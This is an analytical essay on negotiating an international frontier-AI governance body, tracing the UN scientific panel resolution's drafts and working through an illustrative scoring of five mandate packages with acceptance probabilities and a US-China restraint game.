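Even if the final wording matches a request, the request may not have caused it. Most of the talks took place behind closed doors. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) reports that the organisers invited companies, academics and civil society only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time. Still, the limit to existing research is close to what business asked for and the opposite of what the developing countries wanted. The resolution does not even include a power to commission studies, which would have been a very modest version of the power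 to fund research.

The intermediate drafts are more informative than the first and last versions. The first revision, of 15 May, added a Plenary on AI, where governments would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* explains that the revision also added an independent committee of 20 to appoint the panel, half elected by governments and half chosen by the Secretary-General. The Plenary partly met the developing countries' wish for government control, but the committee was close to the idea they had already rejected.

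The next draft, three weeks later, removed both. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that it also introduced the word "non-prescriptive" and dropped the names of the UN bodies that would support the panel. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the human rights group Global Partners Digital, called the changes a "clear regression" because the appointments now depended more on states. The developing countries were also dissatisfied and said they could not support the text.

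In August the G77 countries joined the consensus anyway. The final resolution gave them up to two discussions a year between the panel's chairs and the full Assembly, much less than a plenary of their own. It also required voluntary contributions to be public, as they had asked. In their statement, they warned others not to mistake flexibility for a willingness to compromise on core priorities, above all help with building capacity. Their earlier claim that they were "not in a position to support the current draft" was evidently a bargaining position, and they could do without the plenary of governments they had wanted.

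The Dialogue's planned outcome became weaker over successive drafts. Under the May draft, the Assembly would have adopted a declaration on AI governance. By the third revision (UN, 2025), this had become a resolution to be agreed before a review of the UN's digital work. The fourth revision replaced that too, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, and the adopted text provides only for "common understandings" that will feed into the review. Anyone who hopes to add powers to the Dialogue can conclude that many governments wanted it to produce something but could not agree on a formal text, even about general principles.

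The military exclusion, by contrast, became stricter with each draft. The second revision described the earlier digital compact as covering the non-military domain, and the third described the resolution itself as focused on that domain. The fourth, also from the UN (2025), limited all activities of the panel and the Dialogue to it. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) asks how the panel will then treat technology with both civilian and military uses, which includes every frontier model. An inspection clause would immediately raise the same question.

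On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the Costa Rican and Spanish ambassadors in charge, placed the fourth revision of the draft resolution under a silence procedure, which meant it would pass unless somebody objected by 1 p.m. the next day. This method is quick, but silence can mean that a country agrees, is indifferent, or has not yet sent its ambassador instructions. Somebody presumably objected, because the UN's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Draft resolution* (2025) includes a fifth revision dated 1 August.

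Outside experts used the zero draft as a single text and proposed changes to it. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested replacing the 40 individual advisers with a council of 40 member states. The council would approve the panel's annual report, by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. Any state could record its dissent in a footnote, but changing the experts' words would also require a two-thirds majority. Governments did not adopt the proposal.

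The panel and the Dialogue have wide membership and few powers because their drafters kept the support of all 193 states by removing whatever any important group would not accept. Six months later, the United States objected to what was left. A stronger mandate would probably lose some of those states at the start, so its drafters should decide beforehand which ones they can do without.

### Surveys and negotiation exercises

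Researchers can test treaty terms on people outside the negotiations. In a survey experiment, they describe an agreement to each respondent and vary some of its terms at random. If respondents who read that China has joined support the agreement more than those who read that it has not, and nothing else differs, China's membership explains the difference.

Published work from 2025 and 2026 seems to include no experiments that vary the terms of a frontier AI agreement and report their samples and effects. Opinion polls on AI treaties exist, but asking whether people favour "an international agreement on AI" does not show which agreement they have in mind. Climate research offers better models. In a study published in 2013, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve surveyed about 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. They varied a climate agreement's cost, the number of participating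 countries, the penalty for violations and the monitoring body. Support was higher when costs were lower, more countries joined and violators faced a small penalty. The pattern was similar in all four countries.

A survey about an AI treaty could vary who inspects data centres, how long a pause lasts and whether China takes part. Although the public does not negotiate treaties, its answers can help a president judge how hard it would be to get one through the Senate. Such surveys are less useful in China, where respondents may hesitate to disagree with their government and no election depends on their views.

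Surveys of officials reach people closer to the decision. In a 2014 study of trade treaties, Emilie Hafner-Burton, Brad LeVeck and David Victor compared 92 American policy elites with 509 university students. An enforcement mechanism made people more willing to ratify, but skill at predicting how others would behave in strategic games had about twice as large an effect. The same ministry might therefore respond differently to a draft AI mandate depending on which official it sends to negotiate.

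Small samples are the usual problem. If half of respondents support a treaty without inspections, researchers need nearly 1,600 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points when inspections are added. With 92 officials split into two groups of 46, they could reliably detect only a change of about 29 points, and few clauses would shift support that much. Researchers can work around this by testing many versions on the public first and taking the two or three most promising to officials. Joshua Kertzer's 2022 review of 162 pairs of experimental results supports this approach. It found that political elites and the public differ less in their responses than scholars tend to assume.

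In a negotiation exercise, people play the parties. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported in 2024 on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players run governments and AI companies during a race to build more powerful systems. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. The report relies on the facilitators' impressions, which are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

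Economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran a more controlled experiment on climate in 2012. Groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. Players nearly always cooperated when they knew exactly how much was needed, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold lay, even though they knew crossing it would be costly. Nobody knows what level of capability would make frontier AI development catastrophic, so an agreement that relies on fear of a vague danger may fail for the same reason. A specific agreed limit, even an imperfect one, could be easier to keep.

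Exercises are a good way to find out whether a clause works. An organiser could give players the illustrative pause clause and a simulated break-in, then run the game ten times with a two-thirds vote and ten times with consensus, recording how long each council takes to decide and who blocks a decision. Former officials would spot problems that students miss. But a retired diplomat playing China doesn't answer to factory owners or generals, so his agreement to inspections is poor evidence that China would agree.

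### Asking conditional questions

Asked whether it would accept inspectors, a government that fears its rival will almost certainly say no. Asked whether it would accept them if its rival did, it may say something more useful. The condition has to be precise. A negotiator could put these questions to American officials, and the mirror image to Chinese ones:

1. "Would you admit inspectors to your large data centres if China admitted them to its own a month earlier?"
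2. "Would you still do so if both sides started on the same day?"
3. "Would you still do so if China exempted its military sites?"
4. "Would you still do so if inspectors could not rule out one hidden site?"

Starting with the most favourable conditions and removing them one at a time shows where a government's answer changes. The reverse order is less reliable, because a government that has refused the hardest version of the mandate will want to sound consistent when it hears the easier ones. If American officials say yes to the first two questions and no to the third, military sites are the problem, and more work on hidden sites can wait.

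"The same inspections" can also mean either the same number of visits or the same share of sites. Suppose the United States has 60 large data centres and China has 20. Twelve visits a year to each country would cover 20% of the American sites and 60% of the Chinese ones, if no site were visited twice. China might ask for equal percentages, which would mean 12 visits to the United States and four to China. The question should specify both the number and the share.

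Negotiators may find that reciprocity does not win people over. In a 2014 study, Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz asked people in the United States and 25 other countries about climate policy and found little enthusiasm for a rule under which a country restrains itself only if others do the same. People were more willing to punish violators through trade or public criticism. Attitudes to a military and economic rival may well be different, so it is worth running the same test on AI.

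Neither government will want the other to know that it said yes first. A mediator can collect sealed answers from both and announce the result only if both agree. This hides a government's yes from a rival that refuses, but it doesn't hide the refusal, because a government that said yes can infer it when the mediator announces nothing. The mediator can partly hide refusals by asking about a dozen terms together and reporting only how many both accepted.

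A government can also give a conditional yes with little risk if it expects its rival to refuse. The United States could agree to inspections "if China does", confident that China will not, and then blame Beijing for the failure. To test such an answer, the negotiator can ask for a small first step that both sides would take within 60 days of agreeing, such as admitting three foreign engineers to one civilian data centre. A government that means its yes should be able to name the data centre it would open.

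## A worked comparison of five draft mandates

Suppose a negotiator drafts five new packages and wants to know which the parties would accept. The scores, weights and probabilities in this example are invented, though public statements guided a few of them. A real negotiator would replace them with answers from private soundings and drafts.

- Package A has only a verification research fund of $60 million a year.
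- Package B adds monitoring to A.
- Package C adds inspection to B.
- Package D adds to B the power to convene states and to recommend a 90-day pause by a two-thirds vote. It has no inspections.
- Package E has all six powers.

The parties are the United States, China, the European Union, the Finnish and Norwegian group, a group of developing states, and the frontier developers, treated here as one party. The United States, China and the developers are necessary because they host or carry out most of the work the body would oversee. The other three bring money, markets and legitimacy, but the body could start without one of them.

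### Scoring the packages

The method comes from Howard Raiffa, a Harvard decision theorist. His *Negotiation Analysis Supplement* (2003) explains that the parties first agree on a template that lists the issues and the possible ways to settle each one. Each party then privately scores the possible settlements and works out what it would do if the talks failed. The value of that alternative sets the party's reservation point.

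Raiffa's simplest version scores each issue separately and adds the scores. That would mislead here, because a pause recommendation is worth more when inspectors can check who has stopped. The negotiator therefore scores each package as a whole on four criteria:

1. Restraint of rivals, from 0 to 10.
2. Cost of the party's own restraint, from 0 to −10.
3. Exposure of secrets, from 0 to −10.
4. Money or influence gained or lost, from −10 to 10.

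Each party divides ten points of weight among the criteria. The negotiator multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results to get a total. The United States' total for package C is (5 × 4) − (2 × 3) − (8 × 2) − (1 × 1) = −3. The table gives the weights and scores in the order of the list.

| Party | Weights | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2, −1, −1, 0 | 5, −2, −8, −1 | 4, −4, −1, −2 | 7, −6, −8, −3 |
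| China | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 0, 2 | 2, −1, −1, 2 | 5, −2, −8, 1 | 4, −5, −1, 3 | 7, −6, −8, 4 |
| European Union | 4, 2, 1, 3 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2, −1, −1, 1 | 5, −1, −4, 1 | 4, −2, −1, 1 | 7, −4, −4, 2 |
| Finnish and Norwegian group | 5, 1, 1, 3 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, −1, 1 | 5, −1, −2, 2 | 4, −2, −1, 1 | 7, −3, −2, 3 |
| Developing states | 2, 1, 1, 6 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2, −1, 0, 1 | 5, −1, −1, 0 | 4, −2, 0, 2 | 7, −4, −1, 2 |
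| Frontier developers | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2, −1, −1, 0 | 5, −2, −8, 0 | 4, −4, −1, 0 | 7, −7, −8, −1 |

Two of these rows rest partly on public evidence. The Finnish and Norwegian group gains less influence from D than from C because its leaders would have to defend a power they had avoided requesting. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers of the group's Call chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause. The developers lose little from B because several of them promised in Paris to share warnings about serious incidents, according to Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026).

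### Comparing totals with reservation points

A tick marks each total that reaches the party's reservation point.

| Party | Reservation point | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 5 ✓ | 3 ✓ | −3 | 0 | −9 |
| China | 1 | 7 ✓ | 5 ✓ | −11 | 5 ✓ | −7 |
| European Union | 3 | 4 ✓ | 8 ✓ | 17 ✓ | 14 ✓ | 22 ✓ |
| Finnish and Norwegian group | 6 | 5 | 12 ✓ | 28 ✓ | 20 ✓ | 39 ✓ |
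| Developing states | 4 | 8 ✓ | 9 ✓ | 8 ✓ | 18 ✓ | 21 ✓ |
| Frontier developers | −3 | 4 ✓ | 0 ✓ | −9 | −6 | −24 |

The reservation points differ because the parties have different alternatives if talks fail. The United States could keep its lead and its separate channel with China. The developers' point is negative because they expect to face a harder race and conflicting national rules. The Finnish and Norwegian group would rather keep campaigning for an institution than settle for a fund that others could present as enough.

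All three necessary parties accept A and B and refuse C and E. B also satisfies the other three parties. D fails because the United States and the developers refuse it.

The negotiator should not add the parties' totals together. Each party has its own scale, so one point for China is not worth the same as one point for Finland. Adding would also favour D (51) and E (42), which necessary parties reject, over B (37).

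The American reservation point is the hardest to estimate. Finke suggests that the incentives to sign may be sensitive to the gap in AI capabilities between the leading state and the next. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calculates that even a state with an 80% chance of winning the race might gain from a treaty, depending on how much it values winning and how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

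A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an equal agreement is worth 1 to the leader, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing or catastrophe is worth nothing. Suppose also that the leader has an 80% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 1.5 = 0.84, and it should sign. At 10%, racing is worth 1.08, and it should refuse. The state that is behind could then offer concessions worth at least 0.08, such as a larger contribution to the fund. An American government that became more worried about AI would have a lower reservation point, even if its lead stayed the same.

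### Whether D is easier to accept than C

All three necessary parties give D a higher total than C, even though D lets the body ask companies to stop, which sounds more drastic than inspection. China's total is 16 points higher under D. It gains 21 points because D exposes fewer secrets and 4 through influence, but loses 3 because D restrains rivals less and 6 because China might have to pause. Exposing secrets to an inspector can't be undone, whereas a government can still refuse a recommendation after reading it.

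China would still prefer D even if the scores contained large errors, but the United States would not. The American score of 4 for restraint of rivals depends on Chinese developers often following a recommendation. If American officials thought this less likely and gave D a 3, its total would fall to −4, just below C's −3. D may have less effect, which is part of the reason it is easier to accept.

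Better inspection methods could also reverse the result. Suppose jointly guarded data centres and limits on what inspectors may see improved C's exposure score from −8 to −4 for the United States, China and the developers. C's totals would rise to 5, 1 and −1, and all three would accept it. If the exposure score improved only to −5, China would still refuse. The negotiator could therefore set the research fund a target of finding a method that Chinese engineers agree exposes about half as much as an ordinary inspection.

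### Changing one term at a time

The United States might accept D if a pause recommendation also needed the consent of the state that hosts the developer. The American veto would make an unwelcome pause less likely, but China's veto would lower the American score for restraint of rivals from 4 to 3. The American total would rise from 0 to 3, above the reservation point. The developing states would lose most of their influence over the decision, and their total would fall from 18 to −2. They would then reject D, as the developers already do.

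An expiry date works better in this example. Suppose the power to recommend a pause lapses after three years unless the parties renew it. Each party's expected loss from its own restraint roughly halves, and the score for rivals' restraint again falls by one point. The developers' total rises to −1 and the American total to 2, exactly the reservation point. All six parties now accept D.

The size of the fund matters most for B. Tripling it to $180 million would pay for training and laboratories in developing states, whose total would rise from 9 to 21. The American contribution would grow from $9.9 million to $29.7 million a year, a tiny share of the federal budget, but Congress would have to vote for it. If the difficulty of getting that vote lowers the United States' total by two points, to 1, it refuses.

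| Party | Reservation point | D | D with host consent | D with expiry date | B | B with tripled fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 0 | 3 ✓ | 2 ✓ | 3 ✓ | 1 |
| China | 1 | 5 ✓ | 4 ✓ | 6 ✓ | 5 ✓ | 3 ✓ |
| European Union | 3 | 14 ✓ | 7 ✓ | 12 ✓ | 8 ✓ | 5 ✓ |
| Finnish and Norwegian group | 6 | 20 ✓ | 12 ✓ | 16 ✓ | 12 ✓ | 9 ✓ |
| Developing states | 4 | 18 ✓ | −2 | 17 ✓ | 9 ✓ | 21 ✓ |
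| Frontier developers | −3 | −6 | −5 | −1 ✓ | 0 ✓ | −1 ✓ |

Raiffa argues that negotiators can create joint gains from the parties' differences. Money and influence have a weight of 6 for the developing states and 1 for the United States, so a small American concession can be worth a lot to the developing states. If the negotiator doubled the fund in the version of D with host consent, each side's score on that criterion would move by one point. The American total would fall from 3 to 2 and the developing states' total would rise from −2 to 4, which would put both exactly at their reservation points. Tripling the fund would make the mandate unacceptable to the United States again.

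### Leaders who negotiate at home and abroad

The president, the Senate and the companies may want different things, which a single American total doesn't show. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) describes a leader as negotiating at two tables, one with foreign governments and the other with the legislators, officials and interest groups whose support the leader needs at home. Putnam calls the set of agreements that those at home would ratify a "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

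Ratification in this sense includes any domestic approval the deal needs in practice. An American treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A political declaration does not, but Congress would still have to approve money for the fund. Authoritarian governments also have to negotiate at home. Putnam's example is Japan in 1930, where the military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. A Chinese leader might need his generals to accept inspections and his chip industry to accept a registry.

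Putnam distinguishes a leader who breaks a promise by choice from one who cannot get it ratified. The risk of failed ratification lowers the value of a deal to the other side. Suppose D with an expiry date is worth 6 to China if the United States ratifies it and −5 if China has already made its concessions and the Senate then votes no. China's reservation point is 1. With a 60% chance of ratification, the deal is worth (0.6 × 6) − (0.4 × 5) = 1.6, and China accepts. At 50% it is worth 0.5, and China refuses. China might also exaggerate its doubts to get a better offer.

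Concessions can improve the odds of ratification, but Putnam points out that they have to reach the people whose votes are in doubt. Jimmy Carter's White House offered public works projects to help persuade wavering senators to ratify the Panama Canal Treaty. Placing one of the fund's $5 million test clusters in an undecided senator's state might do more for ratification than a larger concession spread over the whole country.

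Domestic disagreement sometimes helps a negotiator reach an agreement. Putnam gives a case with two possible agreements, here called X and Y. Of the voters at home, 45% would ratify only X, 45% only Y, and 10% either. Each agreement would get 55%, so the negotiator can sign whichever the other side prefers. If 90% would ratify only X and 10% either, the negotiator could sign only X. But 55% is enough only under majority rule. The two-thirds vote that the US Senate requires for treaties would defeat both X and Y in the first case.

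Foreign pressure can also strengthen a minority at home. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise. Putnam found that each policy had powerful supporters inside the government who had been unable to win without the summit. An American official who wanted limits on automated AI research could use a matching Chinese promise in the same way.

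Putnam admits that he offers a metaphor more than a finished theory, and *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) challenges it with archival research on the Vietnam talks. It also requires negotiators to understand each other's domestic politics, and Putnam found that those at Bonn were usually wrong about this. The practical lesson here is to score the president, the Senate and the companies separately before combining them into an American position.

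### Turning scores into probabilities

A party may still reject a draft that reaches its reservation point, because the scores may be wrong. The negotiator can convert the margin, the total minus the reservation point, into a probability of acceptance. One common formula is 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−margin/4</sup>), where the 4 reflects how far the negotiator trusts the scores. A margin of zero gives 50%, and larger margins give higher probabilities.

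For D with an expiry date, the American margin of 0 gives a 50% chance of acceptance, China's margin of 5 gives 78%, and the developers' margin of 2 gives 62%. Multiplying the three gives a 24% chance that all of them accept, but only if their decisions are independent, which is very unlikely here. Without that assumption, the three figures are consistent with any chance of full agreement from zero to 50%.

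A better calculation follows the order in which the parties might commit themselves:

1. China accepts with a probability of 78%.
2. If China has accepted, the United States accepts with a probability of 60%.
3. If both have accepted, the developers accept with a probability of 80%, because both their governments now want the deal.

The chance that all three accept is 0.78 × 0.60 × 0.80, or about 37%. Only the assumption about how the answers are connected has changed; the separate probabilities are still 50%, 78% and 62%.

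One government's support can also make the other less likely to accept. Raiffa lists "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of an offer because an opponent made it, among the errors negotiators make. If China's support made American officials suspicious and cut their probability of accepting to 40%, the chance that both governments accept would be 31%, compared with the 39% obtained by multiplying their separate probabilities. The negotiator should therefore ask each party how it would respond if the other accepted and how it would respond if the other refused.

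### When each rival accepts only if the other does

Suppose the United States will accept if China does, and China will accept if the United States does. Then both could accept, or both could refuse. Having the agreement take effect only if both ratify it does not settle which happens, because neither has to ratify first. After signing, each still has to believe the other will comply.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses this problem with a model of two countries that can each restrain AI development or race. The table applies invented payoffs to that model for the period before anyone detects cheating.

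| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 6 each | United States 0, China 10 |
| United States races | United States 10, China 0 | 3 each |

If one country cheats and the other finds out in time, both go back to racing and each gets 3. Cheating against an honest rival therefore yields 10 if it goes unnoticed and 3 if it is caught in time. For honesty to yield at least as much, monitoring has to catch cheating in time with a probability of at least 4/7, or 57%. Monitoring also reduces payoffs. Restraint is worth only 3 points more than racing, so a country that lost more than 3 points to monitoring would do better to stay out.

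The time available to respond also matters in this model. Suppose useful evidence of cheating turns up at random, on average *m* times a year, and the other country has *w* years in which to respond. The chance that it finds nothing in time is e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. With these payoffs, *mw* has to be at least 0.85, which takes 1.7 findings a year if the country has six months to respond and about ten if it has one month. Suppose the monitoring needed for each additional yearly finding lowers each country's payoff by 0.4 points. Each country would then accept enough monitoring for at most 7.5 findings a year, so the agreement would be feasible with six months to respond but not with one.

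Even a feasible agreement can fail, because a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. The same payoffs show how much trust each needs. Suppose the reports under D catch cheating in time with a probability of 60%, and inspections under C raise this to 90%:

| | D, 60% caught | C, 90% caught |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from restraint if the rival restrains | 6 | 6 |
| Payoff from racing if the rival restrains | 5.8 | 3.7 |
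| Payoff from restraint if the rival races | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Payoff from racing if the rival races | 3 | 3 |
| Confidence in the rival needed to choose restraint | 86% | 12% |

Under D, each government has to be at least 86% sure that the other will comply. Under C, 12% is enough, because a government that trusts the wrong partner finds out quickly. D is therefore easier to sign than C but much harder to keep. This is a strong reason to treat D as a stage on the way to inspections, or to keep its first pauses short enough that neither side would much regret them.

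The two sides do not always need to act at the same time. After Bonn, West Germany and Japan carried out their promises more than six months before Carter decided on his, and he still kept his word because breaking it would have had serious consequences. But West Germany and Japan were American allies, and none of the three countries thought that waiting might lose it an arms race.

### The problem of false precision

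The obvious criticism is that this method makes guesses look like measurements. No official knows whether exposing a data centre should score −8 or −6. In the example, the United States accepts D with an expiry date by a margin of zero. If the negotiator moved half a point of American weight from restraint of rivals to the cost of its own restraint, that total would fall to −0.5 and B's to 1.5, and the United States would refuse both.

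Adding the scores also assumes that a large enough gain on one issue can make up for any loss on another. A general may think that no amount of restraint on China could compensate for showing an inspector a military model. The negotiator should record that as a refusal, whatever the total score. Even exact scores would not determine the result. Raiffa gave untrained students precise scores and reservation points, and was surprised by how much their final contracts varied.

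The best reply is to use the scores only for conclusions that would hold even if the scores were badly wrong. If every total were off by up to three points in either direction, the necessary parties would still accept A, and at least one of them would still refuse C and E. B and D could go either way, so the negotiator should spend the next round of soundings on those two. Officials make the same comparisons without scores, but then their colleagues cannot see which assumption they disagree about.

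Diplomats have used such methods for real negotiations. *Negotiation of International Oil Tanker Standards* describes how an American team used a scoring model that included many other countries' views to prepare for a conference on tanker safety and pollution, revising the model as it went. A template can help even if nobody agrees on the numbers. Raiffa recounts how European governments failed to settle rules for natural gas under the Irish and Dutch presidencies of the EU. In 1997 Luxembourg used a template to help them share information about their interests, and found terms that all of them could accept.

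Officials who distrust numbers can rank whole packages instead. Wachowicz and Roszkowska (2022), in *Can holistic declaration of preferences improve a negotiation offer scoring system?*, studied a method that derives scores from such rankings. An American official might find it easier to say that he prefers B to D than to explain why inspection deserves −8. If his ranking contradicted the totals, the negotiator would have to correct the weights or look for a concern that the four criteria don't cover.
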